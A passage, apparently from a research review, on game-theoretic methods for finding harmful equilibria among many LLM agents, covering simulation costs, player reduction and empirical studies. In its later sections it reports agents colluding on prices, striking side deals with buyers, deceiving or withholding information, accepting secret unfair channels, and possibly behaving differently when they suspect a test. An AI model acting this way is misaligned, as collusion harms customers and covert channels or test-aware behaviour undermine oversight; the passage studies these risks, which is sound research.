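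More capable models may not solve the problem either. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reasoning models can free-ride more in public goods games. A simple theory of selection may also predict the wrong response to higher stakes. In the copying model used in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), larger payoffs make defection spread more, but the five language models tested became more cooperative overall as payoffs grew, perhaps partly because of the prompts.

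Real users also have reasons to stay with an assistant that earns less, such as brand loyalty or the cost of switching. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves these out, and present the results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise forecasts. The simulation shows where copying tends to lead, but not how long a real population would take to get there.

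### Imitation compared with best responses

Replicator dynamics can't add new strategies, because a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, random changes can bring back a combination that has died out, but only one of the original six. A best-response search such as PSRO can train a new program, but finding an equilibrium this way doesn't show that a population of users would reach it.

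Copying can also lead players away from a Nash equilibrium. In the collective-risk game, suppose exactly 32 of 64 players contribute in a single round. Each contributor gets 2 and each of the others gets 3. A contributor who stopped would cause the group to miss the threshold and would get only 1, so nobody gains by switching alone. A best-response search would therefore confirm this as an equilibrium, and it has the highest possible welfare. But a contributor who imitates higher earners would still stop contributing and end up with 1, because they look at the 3 that others get now and not, as the regret test does, at what they would get after switching.

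An analyst can combine the two methods by adding strategies to the table with a best-response search, then simulating how users would move among them. In the games Willis and colleagues studied, the search might find a program that exploits the collective programs even more effectively, or one that sustains cooperation in a group of 64. Their simulation could not have found either, because a model wrote all its programs before any copying began, when asked for a collective or selfish strategy.

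## How cost grows with the number of agents

Best-response searches and simulations of copying both rely on estimated payoffs, and estimating them takes more work as the number of agents grows. The total cost of an analysis is

profiles × runs per profile × cost per run + training of best responses

The main difficulty is the number of strategy profiles. Every shortcut that reduces this number relies on an assumption about how agents affect one another, and some harmful equilibria depend on effects that the assumption rules out.

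### Counting profiles

With n players and k strategies each, there are kⁿ profiles. If the players are interchangeable, all that matters is how many of them use each strategy. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, explain the count with a row of symbols: n dots for the players and k − 1 bars to separate the strategies. Each arrangement is one profile, so there are C(n + k − 1, n) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For the auction with three bidders and three fractions, this gives C(5, 3) = 10. With five strategies, the numbers are:

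| Players | Profiles, players all different | Profiles, players interchangeable | Deviations from one pure profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 | 40 |
| 25 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 23,751 | 100 |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 | 400 |

Adding strategies also adds many profiles to simulate. With 100 interchangeable players, going from five strategies to six multiplies the number of profiles by 21. Wiedenbeck and Wellman calculate that 15 agents with 15 strategies have over 77 million profiles, which would take more than two years to simulate at one second each.

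Players are interchangeable only if they have the same strategies and payoffs, and if each player's payoff depends on how many others choose each strategy, not on which ones do. Users who send similar assistants to the same online service may roughly meet these conditions. Buyers are not interchangeable with sellers, but an analyst can treat each side as a group of interchangeable players and multiply the number of profiles for one side by the number for the other. Ten buyers and ten sellers with five strategies each have about a million profiles, whereas 20 interchangeable traders with five strategies would have 10,626.

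PSRO makes the table grow in every round. If each of ten distinct players gains one strategy per round, the table has 20¹⁰ (about 10¹³) cells after 20 rounds, and the last round adds 40% of them. If the players are interchangeable, they can share one list of strategies, which cuts the table to about 20 million cells.

Sharing a list of strategies also reduces training, because players who share one need only one new response per round between them. Over 20 rounds they need 20 responses, while ten players with separate lists need 200. Besides their own method of sharing recorded games, Bighashdel and colleagues review several ways to train responses with less time or computation, none of which changes the number of responses needed. Training responses in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Learning a model of the simulator and querying that instead reduces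 the amount of simulation, provided the model is accurate. A single neural network can also represent all the strategies, so that each new one starts from what the network has already learned.

### Checking one candidate

Checking a single pure profile takes little computation even in a large game, because the profile has only n(k − 1) deviations. With 100 interchangeable players and five strategies, that is 400 deviations, but only four are distinct if every player uses the same strategy.

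Mixtures take more work, because the analyst needs every profile that the mixture can produce and every profile in which one player departs from it. For 100 interchangeable players with five strategies, a mixture of two strategies requires 401 profiles and a mixture of three requires 15,251. A mixture of all five requires the whole table.

Searches of large games therefore tend to look for equilibria that use few strategies. Brinkman (2018), in *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, studied simulated markets, the largest of which had more than 10⁵⁷ profiles. The search began with games in which every trader had to use the same strategy and added successful deviations, much as in the network security study. It did this only up to a size limit, so it can easily miss a harmful equilibrium in which traders use many strategies.

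Wellman and colleagues describe another way to choose what to simulate next, called minimum-regret-first search. For each profile simulated so far, the program records the largest gain from any deviation it has tried. It then tries another deviation from the profile where that gain is smallest. This usually confirms a profile with low regret after simulating only a small part of the table. An analyst looking for harm could instead start with the most harmful profile that the search has not ruled out.

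### How many runs a profile needs

The number of runs per profile grows much more slowly. Suppose a payoff can vary over a range of c, and the analyst averages m independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the average is off by ε or more to

2 · exp(−2mε²/c²)

An empirical game contains many payoffs, and all of them should be accurate at once. Let |Γ| be the number of payoffs in the table. The chance that at least one is off by ε or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, or |Γ| times the expression above. Setting this to at most δ and solving for m gives

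m ≥ c² · ln(2|Γ|/δ) / (2ε²)

A game with n interchangeable players and k strategies has k · C(n + k − 2, n − 1) payoffs, because each payoff depends only on the player's own strategy and on how many of the other n − 1 players use each strategy. With five strategies, ten players have 3,575 payoffs and 100 players have about 22 million. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 after 2,375 runs per profile for ten players and 4,121 for 100.

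Going from ten players to 100 multiplies the number of profiles by about 4,600, but the runs per profile less than double because the number of payoffs appears only inside a logarithm. The total rises from about 2.4 million runs to about 19 billion. Halving ε quadruples the runs for any number of players.

The bound assumes that payoffs vary as much as their range allows. Bennett's inequality gives a bound that also accounts for their variance. Payoffs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, and at that maximum a ten-player game would need 2,533 runs per profile, slightly more than before. If no payoff had a variance above 0.01, it would need only 254.

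An analyst can also prune profiles, which means stopping their simulation early. Wellman and colleagues describe two rules for this. One drops a profile once its payoffs are estimated accurately enough, which happens soonest when the payoffs vary little. The other drops a profile once its regret is almost certainly too high for it to be an equilibrium. They tried both rules in an auction with three bidders, four goods and six bidding fractions, and the regret rule accounted for a larger share of the reduction in simulation as the required accuracy rose.

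Dropping pure profiles because of their regret makes sense only when searching for pure equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, at least one player would gain by switching in each of the nine pure profiles, so the rule would eventually drop them all. The equilibrium is a mixture of those profiles, so the analyst needs their payoffs to find it.

Control variates reduce the number of runs needed by correcting for random differences between them. In the supply chain tournament, one run took seven hours of processor time, and the payoffs depended heavily on customers' demand for PCs, which varied randomly. The researchers estimated how much payoffs rose with demand, then adjusted each result to average demand. For example, if each extra unit of demand adds 2 to an agent's payoff, they would subtract 10 from the result of a run where demand was 5 units above average. The adjustment reduced the simulation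 needed by up to half. Six agents with three strategies have 28 profiles, so 100 runs of each would take 19,600 processor-hours, and halving that would save more than a year on one processor.

### A few players standing for many

Player reduction cuts the number of profiles. The analyst replaces a game of many interchangeable players with a game with only a few, takes its payoffs from simulations of the full population, and treats equilibria of the small game as candidate equilibria of the large one. The method has three main versions.

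*Approximate Strategic Reasoning Through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games* (Wellman et al., 2005) proposed hierarchical reduction, which replaces the full game with a smaller one where each player controls an equal share of the agents. If 25 agents are reduced to five players, each player chooses one strategy for five agents. With five available strategies, this requires 126 strategy profiles instead of 23,751.

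The reduced game can have the wrong equilibria because a Nash equilibrium depends on what one agent can gain alone, and the reduced game contains only moves by groups of five. In the public goods game with 25 agents and a fund that multiplies contributions by six, an agent that stops contributing gains 1 − 6/25 = 0.76, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep their unit. In the reduced game, five agents stop together. Each keeps 1 but loses 5 × 6/25 = 1.2, which leaves each of them 0.2 worse off, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute. The full game's equilibrium is the worst outcome for the group, while the reduced game's is the best. Wiedenbeck and Wellman give a similar example in which agents pay to create links in a network. If a group withdrew its links, the network would collapse, but one agent could withdraw its own and still benefit from the network.

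Twins reduction avoids this problem by using a game with two players. Each player's payoff is what one agent would earn if the other 24 all played the opponent's strategy, so the payoffs show what a single agent gains by switching. The method needs only 25 profiles, but no profile includes more than two strategies because the other 24 agents always play the same one.

Wiedenbeck and Wellman's own method, deviation-preserving reduction, allows more players. With five, each player again sees itself as a single agent, and each of the other four players stands for six agents. Suppose two of the five players use strategy A, one uses B and two use C. The payoffs then come from the following simulations of 25 agents:

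| Reduction | Payoff to a player using | Agents using A | Agents using B | Agents using C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A, B or C | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Deviation-preserving | A | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Deviation-preserving | B | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Deviation-preserving | C | 12 | 6 | 7 |

In general, reducing a game with k strategies to p players requires simulating k · C(p + k − 2, p − 1) profiles. Here that is 350, about 1.5% of the full table. In the market Wright tested, with 25 ordinary traders and ten strategies, the same reduction cut the number of profiles from more than 52 million to 7,150.

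A profile in which every agent uses the same pure strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game, because the reduced game includes the actual payoff to one agent that switches while the other 24 do not. For mixed strategies, the method is an approximation.

Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested it on 250 games of each of three types, all with 12 agents and six strategies, which is small enough to solve in full. In congestion games, a resource loses value as more agents choose it. In local-effect games, a strategy's payoff depends on how many agents use it or related strategies. The credit network game simulates agents that decide whom to lend to. The table compares two reductions that each need 126 profiles. It gives the average number of strategies used in the equilibrium of the reduced game or the full game, but not both.

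| Game | Hierarchical, 4 players | Deviation-preserving, 3 players |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Local-effect | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Credit network | 3.72 | 1.64 |

Deviation-preserving reduction is clearly better for the same amount of simulation, though it still gets more than one strategy wrong in the credit network. The researchers computed one equilibrium per game, always starting from equal shares of every strategy. The tests therefore measure how close that equilibrium is to the full game's, but not how many other equilibria the reduction loses, which matters more when searching for harmful equilibria.

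Brinkman used the method with four or six players to analyse financial markets with up to 216 agents. With 216 agents and six players, each of the other five players would stand for 43 agents. According to Wellman and colleagues, Brinkman checked the results statistically and found that the reduction caused little regret compared with the ordinary variability of the simulations. Brinkman notes that the approximation usually works well if no single other agent has much effect on a player's payoff, which is plausible in a market with hundreds of small traders. In one of the studies, price shocks were more severe but ended much sooner when the market included traders who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

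### A threshold between the multiples of six

A single agent's choice can matter a great deal when a group needs a minimum number of contributors. Suppose each of 25 agents can contribute by giving up 1 unit of payoff. If at least ten contribute, all 25 receive 2 units. Otherwise, nobody receives anything.

The game is in equilibrium when exactly ten agents contribute. Each contributor gets 2 − 1 = 1 and would get 0 by stopping, because the group would then be one contributor short. Each of the other 15 agents gets 2 and would get 1 by contributing. The total payoff is 40, the highest possible. The game is also in equilibrium when nobody contributes, because a lone contributor would get −1 instead of 0. The total payoff is then 0.

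If the game is reduced to five players, the other four players stand for six agents each, so the number of other contributors can only be 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24. An agent's decision makes a difference only when exactly nine others contribute, which can't happen in the reduced game. Contributing therefore always lowers an agent's payoff by 1. The equilibrium with ten contributors disappears, and an analyst would conclude that the group is bound to fail.

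The same arithmetic can make the reduced game miss a harmful equilibrium. Suppose the agents are 25 sellers, and "contributing" means holding back stock, which costs a seller 1 but raises the market price if at least ten sellers do it. Every seller then gains 2 from the higher price, at the customers' expense. The full game has an equilibrium in which ten sellers hold back stock and keep the price high, but in the reduced game the only equilibrium is the competitive one, in which no seller holds back stock.

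The guarantee about pure equilibria doesn't help here, because it covers only profiles in which all the agents do the same thing. Wright gives a related warning about the market with 25 traders. The reduced game leaves out every profile in which the number of other traders using a strategy isn't a multiple of six, so an equilibrium found in it may be spurious if payoffs in those profiles are very different.

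Simulating the full table wouldn't be enough if the analyst then searched only for symmetric equilibria, in which all agents use the same mixture. Wright and Brinkman both describe searches that apply this restriction within each group of interchangeable agents. If every agent contributes with the same probability, the chance that exactly nine of the other 24 contribute is at most about 17%. An agent's average gain from contributing is then at most 0.17 × 2, or about 0.33, which is less than the 1 it gives up, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

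With two strategies, the full table has only 26 profiles, so this game doesn't need to be reduced. The danger is that a reduction will hide a threshold like this one in a game with more strategies. Repeating the reduction with a different number of players can reveal it. With nine players, each of the others stands for three agents, so the number of other contributors can be exactly nine, and an equilibrium with four contributing players appears. For five strategies, using nine players raises the number of profiles from 350 to 2,475. Seven players wouldn't have worked, because each of the others would stand for four agents and the number of other contributors would skip from eight to twelve.

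A sweep over pairs of strategies would take less computation. With five strategies, simulating every split of the 25 agents between each pair takes 245 profiles. A sudden jump in payoffs would show that a single agent's choice can matter and that the reduced game may be misleading. The collective-risk game that Willis and colleagues used has a threshold of this kind, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples.

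### Learning the payoffs

Another approach is to simulate a sample of profiles and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, trained neural networks to do this from a tiny fraction of the game's possible outcomes. The networks take a mixture that all the other agents use and output the expected payoff from each pure strategy against it. A solver can use these payoffs directly, without a complete payoff table.

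This works only if unsimulated profiles resemble those in the sample. A smooth curve fitted through a few points could miss the jump at ten contributors as easily as player reduction does. The choice of sample and model matters a great deal. When Wiedenbeck and Wellman fitted straight lines to payoffs, the resulting equilibria had about ten times as much regret as those from player reduction. Payoffs in their games weren't linear, and random sampling almost never produced the profiles needed to check whether everyone using one strategy is an equilibrium. If 12 agents each pick one of six strategies at random, at least 11 pick the same one about once in six million draws.

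Wellman and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Shao and co-authors that fills in missing payoffs cautiously, to favour equilibria that the available data support well. This is a reasonable precaution against spurious equilibria, but it could cause a search for harm to miss a dangerous profile that nobody has simulated, because little data would support it.

Once payoffs are available, solving a large game is no longer the main obstacle. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, made computing equilibria for many interchangeable players about ten thousand times faster, mainly by storing payoffs in a form that computers can process in bulk. This makes it practical to solve games with dozens to hundreds of players without reducing them to smaller games. A game with 100 players and five strategies has 22 million payoffs, which take up about 180 megabytes.

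They also show that a single solver can miss equilibria. In a game with 100 players and three strategies, they ran two solvers from many starting points. One was replicator dynamics, and the other was gradient descent, which adjusts a mixture step by step to reduce the gains from switching. Both found the same three approximate equilibria. Replicator dynamics alone found two others, and gradient descent alone found six others. Using only replicator dynamics would have missed six of the eleven, and there may be more that neither solver found.

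### Neighbours and infinite populations

The remaining shortcuts rely on the game having a particular structure. In a graphical game, an agent's payoff depends only on its own strategy and those of its neighbours in a network. If each of 100 agents has three neighbours and five strategies, each agent's payoffs fit in a table of 5⁴ = 625 entries, and all 100 agents together need 62,500 entries. The total is the same even if all 100 agents are different, in which case the full table would have 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ profiles. One simulation of the whole network also provides a data point for every agent.

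The assumption that each agent's payoff depends on only a few others suits agents that deal only with a few fixed partners, such as firms in a supply chain. It fails if a common price or a shared server connects everyone. When the analyst doesn't know the network, software can try to learn it from simulated payoffs, and Wellman and colleagues describe several methods. If the software misses a link, the analysis leaves out one agent's influence on another, which might be what makes an outcome harmful.

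Some questions remain hard even with a compact table. The linear program that screens for harmful correlated equilibria would be impossibly large for 100 different agents, because it needs a variable for every profile. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved in 2008 that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for many compact kinds of game, as *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) notes. Finding the worst one is no easier in general, because reversing the sign of the objective turns one problem into the other.

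Mean-field games replace the individual agents with an infinite population, so the number of players is no longer a parameter. A typical agent responds to the share of the population using each strategy. Researchers have adapted empirical game-theoretic analysis and PSRO to these games. A simple payoff table isn't enough, because the payoff when 60% of the population uses a strategy needn't be an average of the payoffs when everyone or no one does. The analyst has to simulate or model different population shares.

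The mean-field assumption is that no single agent affects anyone else. That may be accurate for a million commuters, but it rules out the equilibrium with ten contributors, because adding or removing one agent never matters. The assumption also suits a market of small traders better than one where a single AI provider controls a tenth of the agents. An analyst could model such a provider as a separate player interacting with the crowd.

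### The cost in model calls

When the agents are language models, the number of model calls per run can be as large a problem as the number of profiles. If each agent makes one decision per round, using one call, the number of calls in a run is the number of agents times the number of rounds. Even the small pricing meta-game that Luo and colleagues built from GPT-5 mini, with 21 pairings of strategies, took 84,000 calls.

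The next table repeats this calculation for 20-round games with five strategies, using the number of runs per profile that Hoeffding's inequality requires for an error of 0.05. The last column assumes an illustrative price of a hundredth of a cent per call.

| Game | Profiles | Runs per profile | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 1,001 | 2,375 | 475 million | $48,000 |
| 100 agents | 4,598,126 | 4,121 | 38 trillion | $3.8 billion |
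| 100 agents, reduced to 4 players | 175 | 1,771 | 620 million | $62,000 |

Deviation-preserving reduction cuts the cost of the 100-agent game by a factor of about 60,000. Almost all of the saving comes from running fewer profiles, and each run still has 100 agents. An analyst willing to give up the worst-case guarantee could run each of the 175 profiles 100 times and estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which would take 35 million calls and cost $3,500.

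Communication between agents increases the computation further. If every agent reads a message from every other agent in each round, the text per call grows with the number of agents and the text per run grows with its square, so going from 10 agents to 100 means about 100 times as much text per run. PSRO would add more calls for training, because it takes many games to tell whether each new prompt is an improvement.

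Writing the strategies as code, as Willis and colleagues did, avoids most of these calls because the finished programs run without a model. But a program can respond only to situations its code covers, whereas a language model playing the game itself can respond to an unexpected message from a rival and agree to something nobody planned.

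## Whether deployed agents behave as the equilibria predict

Suppose a search finds that two firms' pricing agents can settle on high prices, and that neither firm would gain by switching to another agent. This is a fact about the simulated game. To conclude that real agents may end up there, an analyst also has to assume that:

- the payoffs match what the agents, or the firms that choose them, are trying to achieve
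- the strategy list covers what the agents can do
- something pushes the agents or the firms towards best responses
- the simulator includes the channels through which the agents can affect one another.

If the model has the wrong payoffs, strategies or channels, the real game may not have this equilibrium. If nothing pushes the agents towards best responses, they may never reach the equilibrium even if it exists. Better oracles can add missing strategies, but they can't correct the other assumptions.

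### How language models play

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro play two games in which self-interest leads to an inefficient equilibrium. In one, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. In the other, a Cournot game, each agent picks a quantity x and earns bx − xX, where b is the value that agent places on a unit and X is the total quantity.

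With two agents and b = 15, each agent picks 5 in the one-round equilibrium and earns 15 × 5 − 5 × 10 = 25. If both pick 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could earn about 31.6 by switching to 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75.

Both agents began with a quantity of 5. In round 2 one cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. When the researchers raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the agent responded with 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent lowered its quantity. Cooperation faded near the end of a run, and in the last round the agent played an exact best response.

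The agents often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning. Yao and colleagues model this with a formula that adds two terms to an agent's own payoff: the other agents' payoffs, weighted by θ, and a penalty for choosing a quantity far from theirs. In the Cournot game, θ rose from 0 to 1 over the first five rounds and was back at 0 in the final round. The researchers fitted the formula to the same runs it explains, so its predictions are still untested. Cooperation also had limits. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total quantity behaved erratically, although the total is all they need to calculate their payoffs. When two agents valued the good very differently, they switched abruptly to best responses.

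Much of the agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round alone gave best responses and reached the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise profit over many rounds, with no further advice, changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. In the cooperative prompt for the capacity game, the researchers explained that everyone gains if all bids fall, and told agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones, so agents that cooperated were largely following instructions.

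These results count against an empirical game whose strategies are single quantities, because its only equilibrium is for both agents to pick 5. They are less of a problem for a meta-game whose strategies are prompts, because its table records the payoff to each prompt, whatever reasoning led to it.

As in the auction with three bidders, the agents gain at the seller's expense. In the Cournot formula, they are buyers who pay a price per unit equal to the total quantity they buy, so when each cuts its quantity from 5 to 3.75, the seller's revenue drops from 100 to about 56.

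Other models might have played differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. The models behaved much alike in games of competition and coordination, and came close to theoretical benchmarks. But in the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

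Nobody can retaliate after the last of the ten rounds, and cooperating in that round gives up at least 1 point whatever the other player does. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 but never in round 10.

Cooperation also changes from one release to the next. It fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. A payoff table built from one generation of models may be inaccurate for the next, and all of these models already have successors.

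A model may also identify the better choice and not make it. In their shared-pool game, Huynh and colleagues asked the models in separate calls whether contributing or keeping had the higher average payoff. Three of the five models mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. With five scripted partners, the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share that most of the models usually contributed anyway. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify a dominant action and then randomise to "stay unpredictable".

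Most tests of whether agents play the predicted equilibria use famous games. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models reproduce textbook solutions to these games from their training data and may behave differently in unfamiliar ones. Teo proposes tests of this idea but has not run them. If Teo is right, equilibrium play in a prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence that agents will play the equilibrium in a procurement market that no textbook covers.

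### Payoffs and stories

An agent may also depart from the predicted equilibrium because it gives weight to something the payoff table leaves out. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 two-player scenarios, each with the structure of one of six standard games. In one, a defence minister and a rival each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves and were shown the story but not the numerical payoffs.

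The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 80% in simple coordination games. Averages for individual models ranged from 33% to 87%. Pairing different models lowered the rate by about six percentage points.

Cobben and colleagues then added the payoffs to the stories as numbers, without changing the incentives. Equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and the best joint outcome became 10.6 points less common in prisoner's dilemmas and in Chicken, a game in which each of two drivers wants the other to swerve and a crash is the worst result for both. That decrease was 15 to 30 points for some models and almost zero for others. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the models chose the equilibrium action in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

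Agents given a payoff table in a simulation will tend to play closer to equilibrium than they would under ordinary instructions. It would be safer to run them with the prompts their owners would use and keep the payoffs only for the analyst's calculations.

Telling an agent its goal can affect its behavior as much as telling it the payoffs. When Huynh and colleagues set the risk of loss to zero, an agent could only lose by contributing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed about 21 of its 40 units. It contributed 0.3 units when the prompt used neutral wording and said that only its own cash mattered. Grok 4.20 contributed about 37 units under both prompts.

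The analyst also has to decide whose payoffs belong in the table. If training has led a model to give weight to civilian deaths, a table that counts only military advantage won't predict the model's advice to a minister on autonomous weapons. But the minister chooses which model to use, and if the minister cares only about military advantage, the same table may predict which model the ministry will use next year.

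In some Chicken scenarios, models crashed because each chose the best response to what it believed the other would do. Cobben and colleagues added messages or agreements indicating that the other side would swerve. Many models then went straight, and because both sides had the same reassurance, the crash rate rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with agreements. A crash is the worst outcome in the game, and it is another failure that is not an equilibrium.

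All of these are single decisions in written stories, and a model may act differently if it suspects a test. A judge model found signs of such suspicion in 0.34% of the reasoning samples, but it could count only suspicions the models wrote down.

### Channels the simulator leaves out

A strategy can respond only to what an agent can observe. Suppose the two firms that each charged 1.92 under the threat of a price war now quote their prices privately, and demand varies too much for either to infer a price cut from its own sales. A firm can then undercut its rival undetected and earn 0.41 per round instead of 0.34, so only the competitive price of 1.47 remains an equilibrium. If customers' agents start passing quotes on to the rival, the threat of a price war deters undercutting again, and the high price is once more an equilibrium.

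In a simulator without these messages, the collusive strategies aren't part of the full game, so neither more rounds of PSRO nor the linear-program screen will find them. Including a channel that turns out not to matter is a smaller mistake. As long as sending messages doesn't directly change payoffs, agents can all ignore them, so every equilibrium of the game without messages remains an equilibrium, and the channel can only add new ones. Some of the new ones may be good. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that Piatti and co-authors found communication critical when language-model agents had to sustain a shared resource.

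Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared markets where sellers could message one another with markets where they could not. Five buyers and five sellers, all GPT-4.1, traded for 30 rounds. A unit was worth 80 to sellers and 100 to buyers, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. With messaging, sellers' asking prices stayed above 90 and grew more alike. Without it, asking prices were no longer above 90 after the first ten rounds.

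The effect of messages on actual trades was less clear. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, and average total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The sellers tried to fix prices but didn't clearly gain from it, so their owners might have no reason to keep them. With only ten sessions of each kind, a modest gain or loss could easily go unnoticed.

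*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a smaller auction with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. The prompts told agents to maximise profit and gave no hint about what the chat was for. Sellers running on models from every developer tested agreed on minimum prices or took turns winning. A separate model scored each game for illegality out of 10, and the share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores are based on what agents wrote and don't measure buyers' losses. The experiment also had no games without chat for comparison.

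When the experimenters blocked messages between sellers, some sellers made deals with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. A simulator with only a seller-to-seller channel could not have produced this arrangement.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned in private to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. Such a protocol forces every agent to announce something, although staying silent can also be a strategy. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suspected in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* that this requirement shapes the result. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation, let them talk freely and didn't mention deception or strategy in the prompts.

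Deception appeared anyway, in 28.65% of messages between agents with aligned goals and 21.65% between competitors. The competitors talked less and hoarded resources, but they weren't more honest. In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents planned to deceive, they sent no deceptive messages, because their plan was to withhold information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports similar reticence in prediction markets, where agents' private messages averaged 83.5 words and their public ones averaged 40.

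A lie detector would miss a harmful silence if every message were true, but an empirical game records payoffs, so the harm appears in its payoff table. This works only if the simulator lets agents stay silent rather than making them choose from a menu of fixed announcements.

Agents may also open channels that the analyst assumed were closed. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret channel to one other player and described it as unfair to the rest. Ten models accepted every time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time, but when the description was neutral they accepted 58% and 100% of offers, respectively. A channel opened only if the chosen partner also agreed, which happened for just 30% of GPT-4.1's offers. A simulator could represent this by letting agents open a channel as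 one of their moves.

### When selection does the work

Agents can end up at a predicted equilibrium without reasoning their way to it. If owners drop the agents that earn lower payoffs, or developers train their models on the behavior that earns higher ones, the remaining agents may act as if they were choosing best responses. Cooperation in the last round, for example, could disappear this way.

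This selection is strong when owners can measure payoffs quickly, trace them to the choice of agent and switch easily. Suppose one agent earns 1% more per deal than another, and results vary across deals with a standard deviation of 20%. An owner would need about 6,300 deals with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large online shop might collect that many in a day, but a household that makes 50 deals a year would need more than a century. Strong selection therefore seems most likely in pricing, trading and advertising, where the losses can fall on customers or other outsiders.

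In other settings, owners may not notice even a large difference. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace in the company's San Francisco office, Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of employees for a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Stronger models negotiated better prices, but the people with weaker agents did not know they were getting worse deals, so they had no reason to ask for a different agent.

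A provider could detect small differences by pooling results from millions of households. It would act on them only if it trained its models to raise users' earnings, which may conflict with other aims such as honesty. Affonso found that OpenAI's small models and Google's trended in opposite directions, which suggests that no common pressure has yet determined how cooperative models are.

Even training on repeated interaction may not produce best responses. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated travellers in New York and opponents who tried to talk them into routes past billboards. After repeated rounds of training, the agents showed only limited strategic behaviour and remained highly vulnerable to persuasion. When agents are neither replaced nor trained, losses can persist. In *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as promises and others treated them as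 empty talk, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted for all ten rounds.

Selection also doesn't necessarily favour the behaviour that looks most alarming. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive made agents deceive more often but didn't help them win.

### Forecasting populations before running them

A stronger test would use the empirical game to forecast what happens in populations that played no part in building it:

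1. Estimate the payoff table from some combinations of agents and set others aside, including different group sizes and starting shares.
2. Publish a forecast for each of these held-out populations, stating which agents their owners will end up using and how much harm will result.
3. Run the populations, letting owners see their earnings and change agents.
4. Compare the forecasts with simpler ones, such as that nobody switches or that everyone copies the top earner.

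Each forecast has to account for the starting share of each strategy, because in a game with several equilibria an analyst could otherwise count almost any result as a success. Running the same population with and without messages would help show whether a forecast failed because of a missing communication channel. Telling only some owners what other agents earn would show how much the result depends on selection.

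A simpler test leaves out the owners and checks only whether payoffs from some combinations of agents predict payoffs in others. Even these predictions could fail. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

No published study appears to have fully tested whether deployed agents behave as the equilibria predict. Huynh and colleagues came close, but they only calculated which model would be favoured by selection and did not test this by letting a population choose its models. *Game of Phones* (2026), in which language models play phone scammers and the bots that bait them, compares the models' mix of tactics with the equilibrium of a payoff table. But that table comes from conversations between the models, so the comparison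 isn't a forecast of how a new population will behave.

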